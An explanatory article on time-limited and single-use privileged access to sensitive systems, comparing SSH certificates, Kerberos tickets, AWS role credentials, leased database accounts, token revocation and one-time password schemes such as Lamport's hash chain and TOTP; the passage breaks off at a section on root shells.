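# Time-limited and single-use privileged access to sensitive computing systems

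## Privileged access and why permanent access is a risk

Privileged access is the ability to administer a computer system or reach its most sensitive data, beyond what ordinary users can do. People who have it can create and delete accounts, change configurations, read stored records and shut machines down. The *privileged user* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines such a user as someone who is authorised, and therefore trusted, to perform security functions that ordinary users are not authorised to perform. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2(7) Privileged User Accounts* reproduces a standard control text that lists the usual jobs, which are managing encryption keys and accounts, and administering databases, systems, networks and websites.

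Organisations have commonly given administrators privileged access permanently. The alternative is to grant it on request, for a limited time or a single use, and revoke it automatically. Any company with a customer database faces this choice, and so do organisations that run clusters for training and running AI models, where the right privileges let someone copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

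A database administrator at an online retailer might need to work on the production database, the live one that holds customers' orders and addresses, for two hours a week. The rest of the time she plans, tests changes on copies and answers mail. If her access is permanent, she has it for all 168 hours of the week but needs it for only two, so it is idle 98.8% of the time.

### From identity to session

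When the administrator connects, the system makes two separate checks. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google engineering book, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user or process, and authorisation as evaluating whether a request from that authenticated party should go ahead. A company can do one well and the other badly, for example by reliably identifying the administrator but letting her delete tables she should not have access to.

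To authenticate, the administrator presents a credential, such as a password, key, certificate or token, that the system accepts as proof of her identity. Many credentials are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. If a stranger copies one and uses it, the database treats the stranger as the administrator. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, uses the word "principal" for the entity that receives authorisations and calls it the unit of accountability. The log therefore records what her account did, but not whether she was the person using it.

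Authorisation depends on a grant, the recorded decision that a given identity may do certain things until a set time. A user with a credential and a grant can open a session, the live connection through which she works. The credential, the grant and the session can end at different times. For example, a grant that expires at four o'clock does not by itself close a session opened at half past three.

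The principle of least privilege concerns how much access a grant should contain. Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder as saying that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main benefit Saltzer and Schroeder claim is that this limits the damage from accident or error, and they mention deliberate misuse only afterwards. People usually apply the principle to what a person may do, while temporary access applies it to when they may do it. Barrett and colleagues recommend temporary access particularly where a system has no fine-grained permissions. If the database offers only one all-powerful administrator role, the company can at least limit the hours during which an administrator holds it.

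Microsoft's Entra ID, a service that manages staff identities for many companies, distinguishes "active" from "eligible" role assignments. An active assignment works without any further step, and one with no end date is the simplest form of standing access. An eligible assignment lets a person switch the role on after a step such as a second identity check, a written reason or someone else's approval. This provides just-in-time access, which is temporary permission that begins when the person needs it and lapses afterwards. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes the same structure, but calls the right to ask an "entitlement" and what the person receives a "grant". It lists database maintenance as one use.

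Under time-limited access, the retailer's administrator has an entitlement that lets her request the production database role for up to, say, two hours. When she needs the role, she requests it and states her reason. The service checks the request against the entitlement, obtains approval if the rules require it, adds the role to her account and removes it when the time is up. Her account can then do no more to the live data than any colleague's.

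Under Microsoft's definitions, someone who activates an eligible role has exactly the same access as someone with a permanent role. Eligibility can also be permanent. If activating the role requires only a password, a thief who has copied that password can activate it too, and the company has gained little more than a log entry.

### Two expressions with double meanings

"Ticket" has two unrelated meanings in this field. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005) specifies Kerberos, a network authentication protocol in which a ticket is a cryptographic object. A GNU reference manual describes it as a record containing the client's identity, a session key, a timestamp and other information, all sealed with the server's secret key. Saltzer and Schroeder's older usage is similar. Their tickets are unforgeable bit patterns, one for each object that a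 principal may access.

In an operations department, a ticket is a work order in a tracking system. Cloud Security Alliance's *Killing Standing Privileges* (2025) uses the word this way in the phrase "ticket-based workflow" for access. A server refuses an expired Kerberos ticket, but closing a work order does not change anyone's access unless software connects the order to the grant. Barrett and colleagues want that software to check that "Ticket #12345" refers to real work, since otherwise an employee can type any number that fits the format.

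"Zero standing privilege" usually leaves some permanent access in place. Bradbury's *The Case for Zero Standing Privileges* describes the ideal as having no account with permanent administrative rights, but concedes that most systems need at least one for emergencies and settles for "near zero". Bradbury is the chief security officer of Okta, which sells access software, so the concession goes against his commercial interest. Microsoft's own service blocks the removal of the last active assignment for its two most powerful identity roles. Some account or service must also always be able to add and remove everyone else's roles.

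In practice, the phrase means that no person holds a permanent privilege in the ordinary course of work. Some auditors already check for this. A configuration baseline for Entra ID (copy at STIG Viewer, 2025) instructs the reviewer to open the list of active assignments and record a finding if any privileged role has an end time of "Permanent". The prescribed fix is to change the assignment from active to eligible. Programs often keep their permanent rights long after staff have lost theirs. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that service accounts and AI agents left out of the scheme amount to a large back door.

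### Four ways the access does harm

A control's effectiveness depends on who is misusing the access. For example, a measure that stops a remote attacker from using stolen access may not prevent damage from an authorized user's typing mistake.

A thief who copies a password, key or token has only that credential, and he uses it from his own machine, often long after the theft. Bradbury describes criminals trading passwords and session tokens that malware has stolen from personal and contractors' devices. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of security incidents, half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak had suffered it within 95 days of the attack. This does not prove that the attackers used the leaked credentials, but it suggests that stolen credentials are traded over weeks, so one valid for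 only two hours would usually have expired before anyone bought it.

An attacker who already controls the administrator's laptop is in a much better position. He can wait until she has passed every identity check and received her approval, then send his own commands through her session or read the new credential as it arrives. Short-lived access limits when he can act and may force him to act while she is watching, but it does not keep him out. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers extracted login secrets from Windows machines, in particular from the memory of the process that handles logins, in 20% of the incidents for which Verizon had enough technical detail. Desktops were far less well protected against this than servers, which matters because administrators log in to desktops too.

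An administrator who decides to sell the customer list doesn't need to steal credentials. Her identity is genuine, her request for access is plausible, and she knows which queries look routine. Verizon counts 766 breaches from the misuse of legitimate privileges in its latest year, about 3% of the total. The motive was convenience in 60% of them, such as when an employee mails company data home to keep working, and money in 33%. The count is probably low, because these people use access that their employer gave them, and Verizon itself says they are hard to detect in real time. A time limit can reduce a dishonest administrator's access from a week to two hours, but that is still enough time to copy a customer list.

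Of the four, the honest operator's mistake is the hardest to prevent with a time limit. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk about Google's own operations, gives an example. An engineer wants to shut down a service for maintenance in one cluster, a group of machines that run as a unit, after user traffic has moved elsewhere. She mistypes the cluster's name and takes down one that is serving users. Pasting from the wrong clipboard or entering a command in the wrong terminal window would do the same. Her credential is genuine and her grant is current, so she correctly passes every check of her identity and of her permission to do this kind of task.

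Mistakes are also common. Verizon attributes 1,750 breaches to error, more than twice as many as to misuse. Developers, system administrators and ordinary users were most often responsible. Google's wrong-cluster shutdown would not be in that count, because Verizon calls an incident a breach only when data has reached an unauthorised party.

Czapiński and Wolafka also calculate how the risk grows with the number of people who have access. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. They assume *p* = 0.1%, which gives just under 1.4% for the 14 engineers who share one service's emergency rota and over 75% for the 1,400 who look after a hundred services. The 0.1% is illustrative rather than measured, but the calculation shows why large companies worry about access that seems harmless in a small team.

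It is not obvious how far temporary access would lower that figure. If all 1,400 held their access for two hours a week, spread evenly, about 17 would hold it at any moment. But all 1,400 would still do the same maintenance, and most mistakes of the wrong-cluster kind happen during maintenance. Temporary access would prevent slips made at other times, such as typing a command meant for a test system into a privileged window left open since the morning. Barrett and colleagues give this as a reason why administrators prefer to raise their privileges for a single command rather than work all day in an all-powerful account. For similar reasons, a NIST requirement reproduced in CSF Tools' *Least Privilege — Privileged Accounts* obliges people with privileged accounts to use ordinary ones for work unrelated to security.

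### The case against standing access

The general argument against permanent access is that privileges are idle most of the time, that idle privileges can be stolen or misused, and that removing them is less of a burden than the harm it prevents. All three premises are plausible, but vendors state them more confidently than the published evidence supports.

Real measurements of how often privileged access sits idle are scarce, and the example of the retailer's administrator was constructed to show idleness. Bradbury cites Microsoft research that found that less than 10% of the permissions granted to Azure applications are ever used. That figure is second-hand, and it concerns the breadth of programs' permissions, whereas the argument for temporary access is mostly about people who hold access during hours when they don't need it. The remedy also differs, because a permission that nobody ever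 uses should be removed, while temporary access is meant for permissions that someone occasionally needs.

Attackers certainly exploit credentials, but the scale is easy to exaggerate. The Cloud Security Alliance, citing an earlier Verizon report, says that nearly 80% of breaches involve credential misuse. In Verizon's 2026 edition, credential abuse was the entry point for 13% of breaches (excluding those that began with error or insider misuse), well behind software vulnerabilities at 31%. Descope, a login software vendor, notes that part of the drop comes from a change in categories. Under the previous year's method, the figure would be 16%, and credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of breaches. The 39% figure is the better guide here because an intruder who enters through an unpatched server still needs privileges to do much, and a standing administrator account is a good source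 of them.

In Verizon's analysis of 157 catalogued techniques for gaining higher privileges or stealing credentials, restricting permissions helps against about 65% and patching against about 10%. These percentages count rare and common techniques equally, and "restricting permissions" covers many measures besides time limits. Still, a company that only patches leaves most of these routes from ordinary user to administrator open.

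The premise about cost is the most doubtful. Czapiński and Wolafka describe how Google reviewed a sample of its outage reports and extrapolated to the rest. Google concluded that its programme could have prevented about 13% of the outages in scope or made them less severe, and that the savings were significantly higher than the investment. But Google published no amounts, and its estimate covers a whole programme of automation, safety checks, rate limits and supervised intermediaries. The estimate therefore doesn't show what time-limited access would achieve alone, especially at a retailer with four administrators and no team to build the tools.

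Barrett and colleagues also list drawbacks of temporary access, including slower work while people wait for authorisation, policies complex enough to need their own tools, and extra demands on developers. These drawbacks affect every use of the access, while the benefit comes only when something goes wrong. They therefore recommend restricting access selectively. In their example classification, any employee may read public data, groups with a business purpose may read sensitive data, and nobody has permanent access to highly sensitive data. The retailer's customer records belong in that last class, unlike its product photographs.

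Outages also last longer when administrators cannot get in, a drawback that Google's calculation does not include. Czapiński and Wolafka plan an emergency route for that case, but they do not quantify the outages that the new checks might prolong.

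## Time limits on credentials, grants and sessions

If the retailer lets its administrator hold the production database role for two hours, it must also choose whether that limit applies to her credential, her grant or her session. If only the credential expires, she cannot log in again, but her existing connection may stay open all night. If only the grant expires, a database that checks permissions only at login will keep running her queries. If only the session ends, she can open another immediately.

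In practice, the effect of a time limit depends on when the system checks it against the clock, which differs among SSH certificates, Kerberos tickets, AWS credentials and leased database accounts.

### How an SSH certificate works

Secure Shell (SSH) is the usual protocol for opening a command line on a remote machine. In the older arrangement, each server keeps a list of the public keys it accepts, and a key stays on the list until someone removes it. With certificates, the server instead trusts an authority that signs a short statement about each user's key. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes the format. It originated in OpenSSH, which has supported it since 2010.

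Suppose the administrator has approval to log in to the database server within the next ten minutes. Her laptop holds a pair of keys, one private and one public. She sends the public key to the signing authority, which checks her grant and runs a command like this one:

```
ssh-keygen -s ca_key -I anna-12345 -n dbadmin -V +10m -z 4711 \
  -O source-address=192.0.2.0/29 anna_key.pub
```

The manual page for OpenBSD's *ssh-keygen* explains the options. The authority signs with its key (`-s`) and adds an identifier that the server will write to its log (`-I`). It specifies the account she may use (`-n`), a validity interval of ten minutes starting now (`-V`) and a serial number (`-z`). A final option restricts her to certain network addresses. The authority could also add `force-command`, which makes the server run one fixed command whatever she asks for.

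When she logs in, her laptop sends the certificate together with a signature made with her private key. The certificate is therefore not a bearer credential. A thief who finds a copy in an email cannot use it without the private key, but one who copies both files from her disk can log in. The server verifies the authority's signature, compares the time with the validity interval, checks that it accepts one of the named accounts and applies the restrictions. Miller's draft requires a server to refuse any certificate with a restriction it does not recognise, so an outdated server rejects the administrator if it cannot enforce a limit on her. The draft also requires the server to ignore unknown extensions, such as an optional permission to forward network traffic.

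The defaults are much less strict. In the OpenBSD 7.0 edition of the manual, a certificate made without `-V` has no practical end date, and one made without `-n` is valid for every user. If a signing service's programmer forgot both options, its certificates would give standing access to every account. Miller's draft is stricter about names, requiring at least one listed name to match, but it still permits certificates that never expire. An auditor should check the intervals inside the certificates, because a company can use certificates without limiting how long they last.

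### The shell that outlives its certificate

The administrator logs in at 9:00 with a certificate that expires at 9:10. At 17:00 her shell is still open and still works.

The server is working correctly. The draft requires a time check when the server makes an authentication or authorisation decision, and an SSH server normally makes that decision at login. After that, the connection depends on encryption keys that the two machines have agreed between themselves. On a long connection they replace those keys from time to time, without checking the user's certificate again. OpenSSH can also carry several sessions over one connection, so malware on her laptop could open a new shell at 17:00 through the connection she made at 9:00, without presenting any credential.

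A session ends when the user logs out, the network fails, the system reboots or a colleague kills the process, but none of these happens on schedule. An idle timeout is more dependable for ending a session that someone has left open, though an intruder can defeat it by staying active. OpenSSH's `ClientAliveInterval` setting, which administrators sometimes mistake for an idle timeout, detects clients that have stopped responding. It doesn't end a forgotten session on a laptop that is still responding automatically.

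A session can end on time only if some component tracks the deadline and can cut the connection. This can be a gateway that relays all SSH traffic, or a job on the server that kills the user's processes when her grant ends. Closing the shell may not be enough, because programs she started in the background can keep running. An intruder may also have used the session to add a login key or an account, and ending the session won't remove either.

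Another solution is to avoid open-ended interactive sessions, which Barrett and colleagues consider difficult to constrain or audit, especially from a compromised workstation. They describe using a forced command to tie a login key to a single script, which receives a configuration file, checks it and restarts a web server. The session then lasts only as long as the script takes to run. However, every administrative task needs its own script, and they find the method hard to extend to many tasks.

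The ten-minute certificate is still useful, since a thief who copies it along with the private key has at most ten minutes to log in. But if a company calls this "ten-minute access", the ten minutes limit only when someone can log in, and their session may last much longer.

### Kerberos tickets

A Kerberos user logs in once to a central server, the key distribution centre, and receives an initial ticket that she can use to get tickets for particular services. Each ticket contains an end time, after which services refuse it. Neuman and colleagues recommend a maximum lifetime of one day in the Kerberos specification. The initial ticket's lifetime matters most because a thief who steals that ticket and its session key can request tickets for other services until it expires.

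Renewable tickets have two deadlines. The client can exchange a ticket for a fresh one before the earlier deadline, and can keep renewing until the later one. The specification recommends a maximum of one week for the later deadline. At each renewal, the centre can check whether anyone has reported the ticket stolen. A week-long job can therefore run on one-day tickets, and a report of theft takes effect within a day instead of a week.

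Services differ in whether they close an open connection when its Kerberos ticket expires. A remote shell opened with a Kerberos ticket or an SSH certificate usually stays open after the credential expires. Network file systems that use Kerberos commonly stop serving files once the ticket has expired, which protects the files but breaks overnight jobs whose owners forgot to renew their tickets.

### Temporary credentials in AWS

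Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, issues temporary credentials to people and programs that take on a "role", a named set of permissions. The client signs every request with these credentials, so AWS can check each time whether they have expired. Commands to AWS stop working when the credentials expire, but anything already started, such as a virtual machine or a direct connection to a database, can keep running.

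AWS role credentials last at least 15 minutes and one hour by default. Each role has its own maximum, which can be set from one to 12 hours, according to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*. If someone uses one role's credentials to take on another role, the new credentials last an hour at most. Two other AWS operations issue temporary credentials on behalf of an individual user account. These can last up to 36 hours, or up to one hour for the root user, who controls the whole AWS account.

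AWS separates the credential from the grant unusually clearly. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke a temporary credential before it expires, but that AWS evaluates the permissions behind it each time someone uses it. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that customers can revoke the credentials but must also change the permissions to stop misuse. Despite the conflicting wording, the practical instruction in both is for customers to stop a thief by changing what the credential allows.

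The AWS console has a button for revoking a role's active sessions. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button attaches a rule to the role that denies all actions to anyone who took on the role before a set time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds in the future because the rule needs time to reach all its systems. The rule affects every current user of the role, so if the retailer's four administrators share one, stopping a thief interrupts all four, and they may lose unsaved work. AWS has also published a way to block only one person's sessions. Neither method helps for long if the thief can still obtain new credentials, for example because he also has an administrator's password.

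### Database accounts on a lease

Many databases have no built-in temporary credentials. An access broker, such as HashiCorp's Vault, can provide them by creating a new account for each request. When an administrator requests access, the broker checks its policy and logs in to the database with its own privileged account. It creates an account with a random name and password, grants it the necessary permissions, and sends the administrator the login details with a time-limited lease. The administrator can renew the lease up to a fixed maximum. When the lease ends, the broker logs in again and deletes the account.

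The credential and the grant thus disappear together, and no two people share a password. But the broker has to delete the account, whereas an SSH certificate expires on its own. If the broker is down or cannot reach the database when the lease ends, the account remains. Some databases offer a partial safeguard. PostgreSQL, for example, lets the broker set an expiry date on the password when it creates the account, but checks that date only at login.

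Deleting the account may not end the session either. In MySQL, another common database, deleting a user takes full effect only when that user's open sessions close. Applications often keep database connections open for hours to save time, so a one-hour lease can allow a day of access. To prevent this, the broker's clean-up procedure also has to close the account's connections.

### Expiry compared with revocation

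A server can enforce a credential's expiry even when cut off from the rest of the company, because the end time is in the credential. Revocation works only after every server that might accept the credential has been told. Miller's draft defines no revocation mechanism for SSH certificates and suggests that servers keep a list of serial numbers to refuse. OpenBSD's version of such a list can take as little as one bit per certificate, but the company still has to deliver it to every machine. If delivery takes 15 minutes, a certificate that lasts ten will expire before the list arrives.

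Very short credential lifetimes can stand in for revocation. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (Avirneni, 2025) proposes, for automated software pipelines, a broker that issues credentials valid for minutes, so that a leaked one is of little use. The paper lists revocation among its open questions. The lack of revocation is tolerable for a five-minute credential, but not if the credential can open a session that lasts all day.

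Expiry depends on accurate clocks. If the database server's clock is five minutes slow, a certificate valid from 9:00 to 9:10 works there from 9:05 to 9:15. The administrator cannot log in for the first five minutes, and a thief can use the certificate for five minutes after it should have expired. Issuers can avoid the initial delay by setting the start time slightly in the past. The Kerberos specification recommends allowing clocks to differ by up to five minutes. This hardly matters for a ticket that lasts a day, but it would double the life of a five-minute ticket. An attacker who controls the servers' time source could also turn their clocks back and make expired credentials valid again.

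Short lifetimes also mean frequent renewals, so everyone comes to depend on the issuing service. A program that renews a one-hour credential halfway through its life can always survive a 30-minute outage of the issuer. With a 15-minute credential, it is guaranteed to survive an outage of only seven and a half minutes, which is a serious constraint for AI training jobs that run for weeks.

Each renewal is a chance to check whether the grant still applies. If the software renews automatically without that check, whoever controls the program has standing access, however soon each credential expires. The later deadline on a renewable Kerberos ticket and the maximum lifetime of a database lease end this access, because renewals cannot extend past them.

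### Longer tokens with fast revocation

Microsoft has moved in the opposite direction for its office services. An application such as Outlook normally presents an access token that lasts about an hour, and Entra ID checks the user's access again when the application requests a new one. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says the company tried shorter lifetimes and found they made the service worse for users and less reliable "without eliminating risks". Microsoft gives no measurements, but the finding is still evidence from an operator with a very large number of users.

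Under continuous access evaluation, Entra ID directly notifies services such as Exchange of important events, including account deletions, password changes, session revocations by an administrator, and findings that a user is at high risk. After such an event, the service refuses the user's token even if it has not expired, and sends the application back to Entra ID, which checks the user again. Because the service can refuse a token at any time, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours.

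A service could instead ask the issuer about each token it receives, or regularly download a list of revoked tokens. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) notes that a draft standard for such a list expired without adoption. When events are sent out, services don't have to keep asking.

Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, argues that the longer token is safer, because a one-hour token that nobody can stop before its next refresh is "the weaker deal". This is right if someone notices the theft quickly. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns that events can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. If the retailer discovers a theft after five minutes and revokes the user's sessions, the thief has had at most 20 minutes, compared with up to 60 for an ordinary token. The advantage disappears if discovery takes longer than 45 minutes.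 If nobody notices, a longer token stolen at a random point in its life has 14 hours left on average, compared with 30 minutes for an ordinary one.

Microsoft's design also has a defence that works even if nobody notices the theft. A company can require that requests come from its own network addresses, and services that support this rule enforce it immediately, so a thief who uses the token from any other address is blocked. A one-hour limit on access tokens gives less protection if the thief has stolen a refresh token, the longer-lasting credential that an application uses to obtain new access tokens, because he can keep replacing the expired ones. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) recommends tying tokens to a device for this reason, and questions whether longer lifetimes are necessarily good.

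Coverage is incomplete but growing. It excludes guest accounts and some combinations of application and service, according to Microsoft's documentation. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, announced support for Azure DevOps, the company's software development service, where a user could previously keep access for up to an hour after losing the account. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Microsoft was also describing instant revocation for tokens held by programs. People editing a document together can still keep access after a policy change until they close the document.

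The end of a temporary administrator's two-hour grant is not among the critical events that Microsoft lists, and changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach the services. Companies often give temporary access by adding someone to a group and later removing her. If the retailer does this, it should test how soon she loses access, and it may have to revoke her sessions when the grant ends. It cannot shorten the token's lifetime instead, because Microsoft ignores custom token lifetimes for applications that use continuous access evaluation. Tokens that last 28 hours but can be revoked quickly seem a reasonable trade-off for a mailbox, but for the production database the retailer would do better to have the database or a gateway enforce a short session limit, with revocation also available.

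### How much exposure a time limit removes

Suppose a company has 50 engineers with standing access. Their accounts are exposed for 50 × 168 = 8,400 account-hours a week. If each engineer instead has access for two hours a week, the total is 100, provided that access ends after two hours. But if each engineer opens one shell a week and leaves it running for eight hours, the total is 400.

Time limits help most against someone who steals a credential and tries it later from his own machine, because it has usually expired by then. Suppose instead that he steals a permanent password that gives privileged access only during a grant, and that grants cover 2 of the 168 hours in a week. If he tries it once at a random time, his chance of success is 1.2%. He can raise his chances by trying repeatedly or by requesting the access himself. Time limits also remove access that everyone has forgotten,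 such as the role an engineer needed for a project that finished last year.

An attacker who already controls an engineer's laptop can wait for her to open a session. Suppose she opens λ sessions a week on average, at random times, and the attacker stays on the laptop for *t* weeks. The number of sessions then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). With an average of one session a week and a wait of two weeks, the chance is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. If she has a fixed maintenance slot every week, the chance is 100%.

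The formula does not include session length, so cutting sessions from two hours to ten minutes leaves the attacker's chance at 86%. Finding him within two days would reduce it to about 25%. If she instead needed access only once every four weeks, his chance over the 14 days would be about 39%. Against this attacker, detecting him faster and needing fewer privileged sessions would help the company more than shortening the sessions.

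Shorter sessions do reduce what the attacker can do once he is in. Over the 14 days he can expect two two-hour sessions, or four hours of access, instead of 336. Copying a terabyte of model weights over a connection limited to one gigabit per second takes about two hours and 13 minutes, so the session limit might hinder him, but he could continue in the next session. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues suggest requiring the engineer to approve the specific request on a separate, hardened phone. Malware on the laptop can still send a command through her session, but she sees the request on the phone and can refuse it.

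A time limit does little against a dishonest or careless engineer, because both do their damage during legitimate access. The remaining 100 account-hours are when engineers change live systems, and a dishonest engineer can choose when her access begins.

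## Credentials that work only once

A single-use credential is one that the system refuses after accepting it once. An expiry time limits only when a credential works, so the administrator could open 50 connections with her ten-minute SSH certificate before it expires. Restricting a credential to one action does not limit the number of uses either. If her certificate carries a forced command that restarts the web server, she can restart it repeatedly. The pipeline credentials Avirneni proposes have both limits, but a pipeline can still reuse them within their approved scope.

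Single use is a defence against replay, in which an attacker records a credential as someone uses it and presents it again later.

### Lamport's hash chain

In *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication*, Lamport (1981) wanted to protect users even if an intruder was listening on the line between their terminal and the computer. Many systems already stored F(x) instead of the password x, where F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This protects users if someone steals the password file, but users still send x over the line, and a listener can send it again.

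Lamport's solution is to apply F repeatedly and use the results in reverse order. For three logins, the administrator's device picks a random secret x and computes a = F(x), b = F(a) and c = F(b). The administrator delivers c to the server by a route nobody can tamper with, such as carrying it there.

| Login | She sends | The server checks that | The server then stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | F(b) = c | b |
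| 2 | a | F(a) = b | a |
| 3 | x | F(x) = a | x |

A thief who records b at the first login cannot reuse it, because the server now stores b and would compare it with F(b), which is c. He needs a, which he could find only by reversing F. Copying the server's database does not help him, since it never holds a password that still works. After three logins, the administrator must start a new chain. Lamport's example has 1,000 passwords. In a later note, Lamport names *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* as the basis of S/KEY, a login system from the research company Bellcore.

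Lamport also solved a problem that affects other single-use schemes. A server restored from a backup has no record of logins since that backup, so it might accept used passwords again. If password 374 is next in the restored server's sequence, and the user can have logged in at most twice since the backup, the server requests password 376 and applies F three times to check it. A listener therefore can't log in with a password recorded since the backup.

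Lamport shows that nobody can calculate the next password from earlier ones. But his claim that no tampering with the line allows an intruder to impersonate the user is too strong, because an intruder who intercepts an unused password and stops it from reaching the server can use it. In the simplest version, the server also tells the user which password to send, so a fake server could ask for the third one first, receive x and calculate the other two.

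### Codes from a counter or a clock

The six-digit codes on phones and key fobs come from two related specifications. *HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005) describes the earlier one, in which the user's device and the server share a secret key and a counter. The device computes a 20-byte keyed hash of the counter and shortens it to a six-digit code. In the specification's example, the last byte of the hash is 5a in hexadecimal. Its second digit, a, stands for ten, so the device takes the four bytes starting at byte 10 (counting from zero). Those bytes are 50ef7f19, or 1,357,872,921 in decimal, and the last six digits, 872921, are the code.

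The device's counter advances each time the user requests a code, but the server's advances only when it accepts one. If the user presses the button by accident, the counters no longer match. The server therefore tries the next *s* counter values, and when one matches, it moves its counter past that value, which also cancels any skipped codes. A larger window *s* makes guessing easier, because an attacker who makes *v* attempts at a *d*-digit code succeeds with a probability of about *sv*/10^*d*. For a six-digit code with a window of ten and five attempts, that is one in 20,000. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend locking the account or adding delays after repeated failures.

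Unlike a hash chain, this scheme requires the server to keep a secret, so a thief who copies the server's keys can generate everyone's codes. A code can also stay valid for days, although it works only once. If the administrator reads one out on Friday to a caller posing as the help desk and does not log in again until Monday, the caller has all weekend to use it.

*TOTP* (M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues, 2011) replaces the counter with the number of 30-second steps since the start of 1970. It recommends allowing at most one extra step for network delay, so a code works for up to a minute. The device shows the same code for the whole step, and a server that checked only whether the code was correct would accept it repeatedly while it remained valid. The specification therefore requires the server to refuse a code it has already accepted.

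Several products have not enforced single use of one-time codes. A bug report at Fedora Hosted gives steps for logging in, resetting a password and logging in again, all with one code. Micro Focus recorded a fault in its access manager that let two sessions authenticate with the same code. Newton (2023), in *TOTP module*, told a user of the FreeRADIUS login server that the module only checks that the code is correct, and that anyone who wants single use must add a store of used codes. SecureAuth's *How To* leaves the choice to the administrator. A company that relies on these codes can check its own system in a minute by trying to log in twice with the same code.

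The server has to keep a record of a used code for as long as it might otherwise accept the code again. In a SecureAuth example that allows a five-minute time offset, that period is five minutes and 30 seconds. Expiry reduces the storage needed to enforce single use, because the server can delete its record of a credential once the credential has expired.

### Single-use secrets passed between programs

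OAuth is the framework behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. After the user logs in, the login server sends the browser back to the application with an authorisation code, which the application exchanges for an access token. The code passes through the browser and may end up in logs, so the OAuth standard makes it single-use. If someone presents the code again, the standard recommends that the server also revoke the tokens it issued the first time, because it cannot tell whether the first or the second use was the thief's.

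HashiCorp's Vault uses single-use tokens to reveal interception. Suppose a deployment system has to deliver a password to a new server. Vault keeps the password and gives the deployment system a wrapping token that works only once. The deployment system passes the token to the server, which exchanges it for the password. If someone else has already used the token, the exchange fails, and the server should raise an alarm.

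By then the thief has the password, so the company has to change it. Unwrapping can also fail without a theft, if the token has expired or an earlier reply was lost. A thief could hide the theft by unwrapping the password, wrapping it in a new token and passing that on, so that the new server's attempt succeeds. To guard against this, the server can check in Vault how the token was created before unwrapping it, and reject it if its origin is unexpected.

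### Marking a credential as used

To enforce single use, a server looks up the credential's identifier, marks it as used and then acts. The lookup and the marking must form one atomic step, which means that no other request can come between them. In a database, a single statement can do both:

```
UPDATE credentials SET used_at = now()
WHERE id = 'c-4711' AND used_at IS NULL AND expires_at > now();
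```

A server can check that a credential is unused and mark it as used in a single database statement, then accept the credential only if that statement changed one row. If the program instead reads the row with one statement and marks it with another, two requests that arrive together could both find the credential unused. An attacker can try to cause this by sending many copies of a request at once.

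Atomic updates are not enough if the service runs on two replicas, each with its own copy of the table. Suppose the replicas exchange updates every 200 milliseconds. A token reaches replica A, which marks it as used and acts. Fifty milliseconds later, a copy of the token reaches replica B, which has not yet received the update, so B also marks the token as used and acts. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) warn in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that attackers can replay authorisation codes in this way.

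The replicas can avoid this by sharing one database, though sharing adds some delay. In a prototype described in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), marking a credential as used took a median of 3.2 milliseconds with the database about one millisecond away. If the database were on another continent and a round trip took 100 milliseconds, every use would take at least that long. If the database failed, nobody could use a credential.

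Three replicas of the database that decide by majority can survive the loss of one, but a replica cut off from the other two must refuse every request. Another option is to assign each credential to one replica and forward all requests for it there, so that an outage blocks only some of the credentials. But a replica that accepts credentials while it cannot reach the replica or database that records their use may let one be used twice. For access to its production database, the retailer should refuse credentials when it cannot check whether they have been used, and rely on its emergency route during an outage.

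### When the reply is lost

Suppose the administrator sends a single-use credential with a command to delete the oldest backup. The server marks the credential as used, deletes the backup and replies, but the network loses the reply. When her client tries again, the server rejects the request because the credential has already been used. She cannot tell whether the backup is gone or the server crashed before deleting it. If she gets a new credential and repeats the command, she may delete a second backup.

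The server can handle retries by storing the outcome with the credential's identifier. When the same request arrives again, the server returns the stored outcome without running the command again, so the credential still authorises only one deletion. The server should also check that the retry comes from the same client and has the same arguments, or a thief could use a spent credential to read the result.

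A crash may leave no record of the action's outcome. If the action changes the same database that records used credentials, one transaction can cover both changes, so that both happen or neither does. This is not possible when the action is a call to an outside service. He and Yu have their broker send that service an identifier derived from the credential. The service can then recognise a repeated request, and the broker can check after a crash whether the operation took place. If the service does not support this, the broker treats the credential as used, and the caller has to apply for a new one.

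He and Yu simulated 50 crashes. In the 25 before the call, nothing ran. In the 25 during or just after it, the broker correctly determined what had happened, and nothing ran twice. This is encouraging, but 25 successes out of 25 are consistent with a failure rate as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Wording the command precisely also helps. Repeating "delete the backup of 3 March" is harmless, but repeating "delete the oldest backup" would delete a second backup.

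### The root shell and the relay attacker

Suppose the retailer issues the administrator a single-use token that logs her in as root, the account with full control of a Unix machine. Even if the server enforces single use perfectly, that one login opens a shell in which she, or an intruder on her laptop, can run any number of commands.

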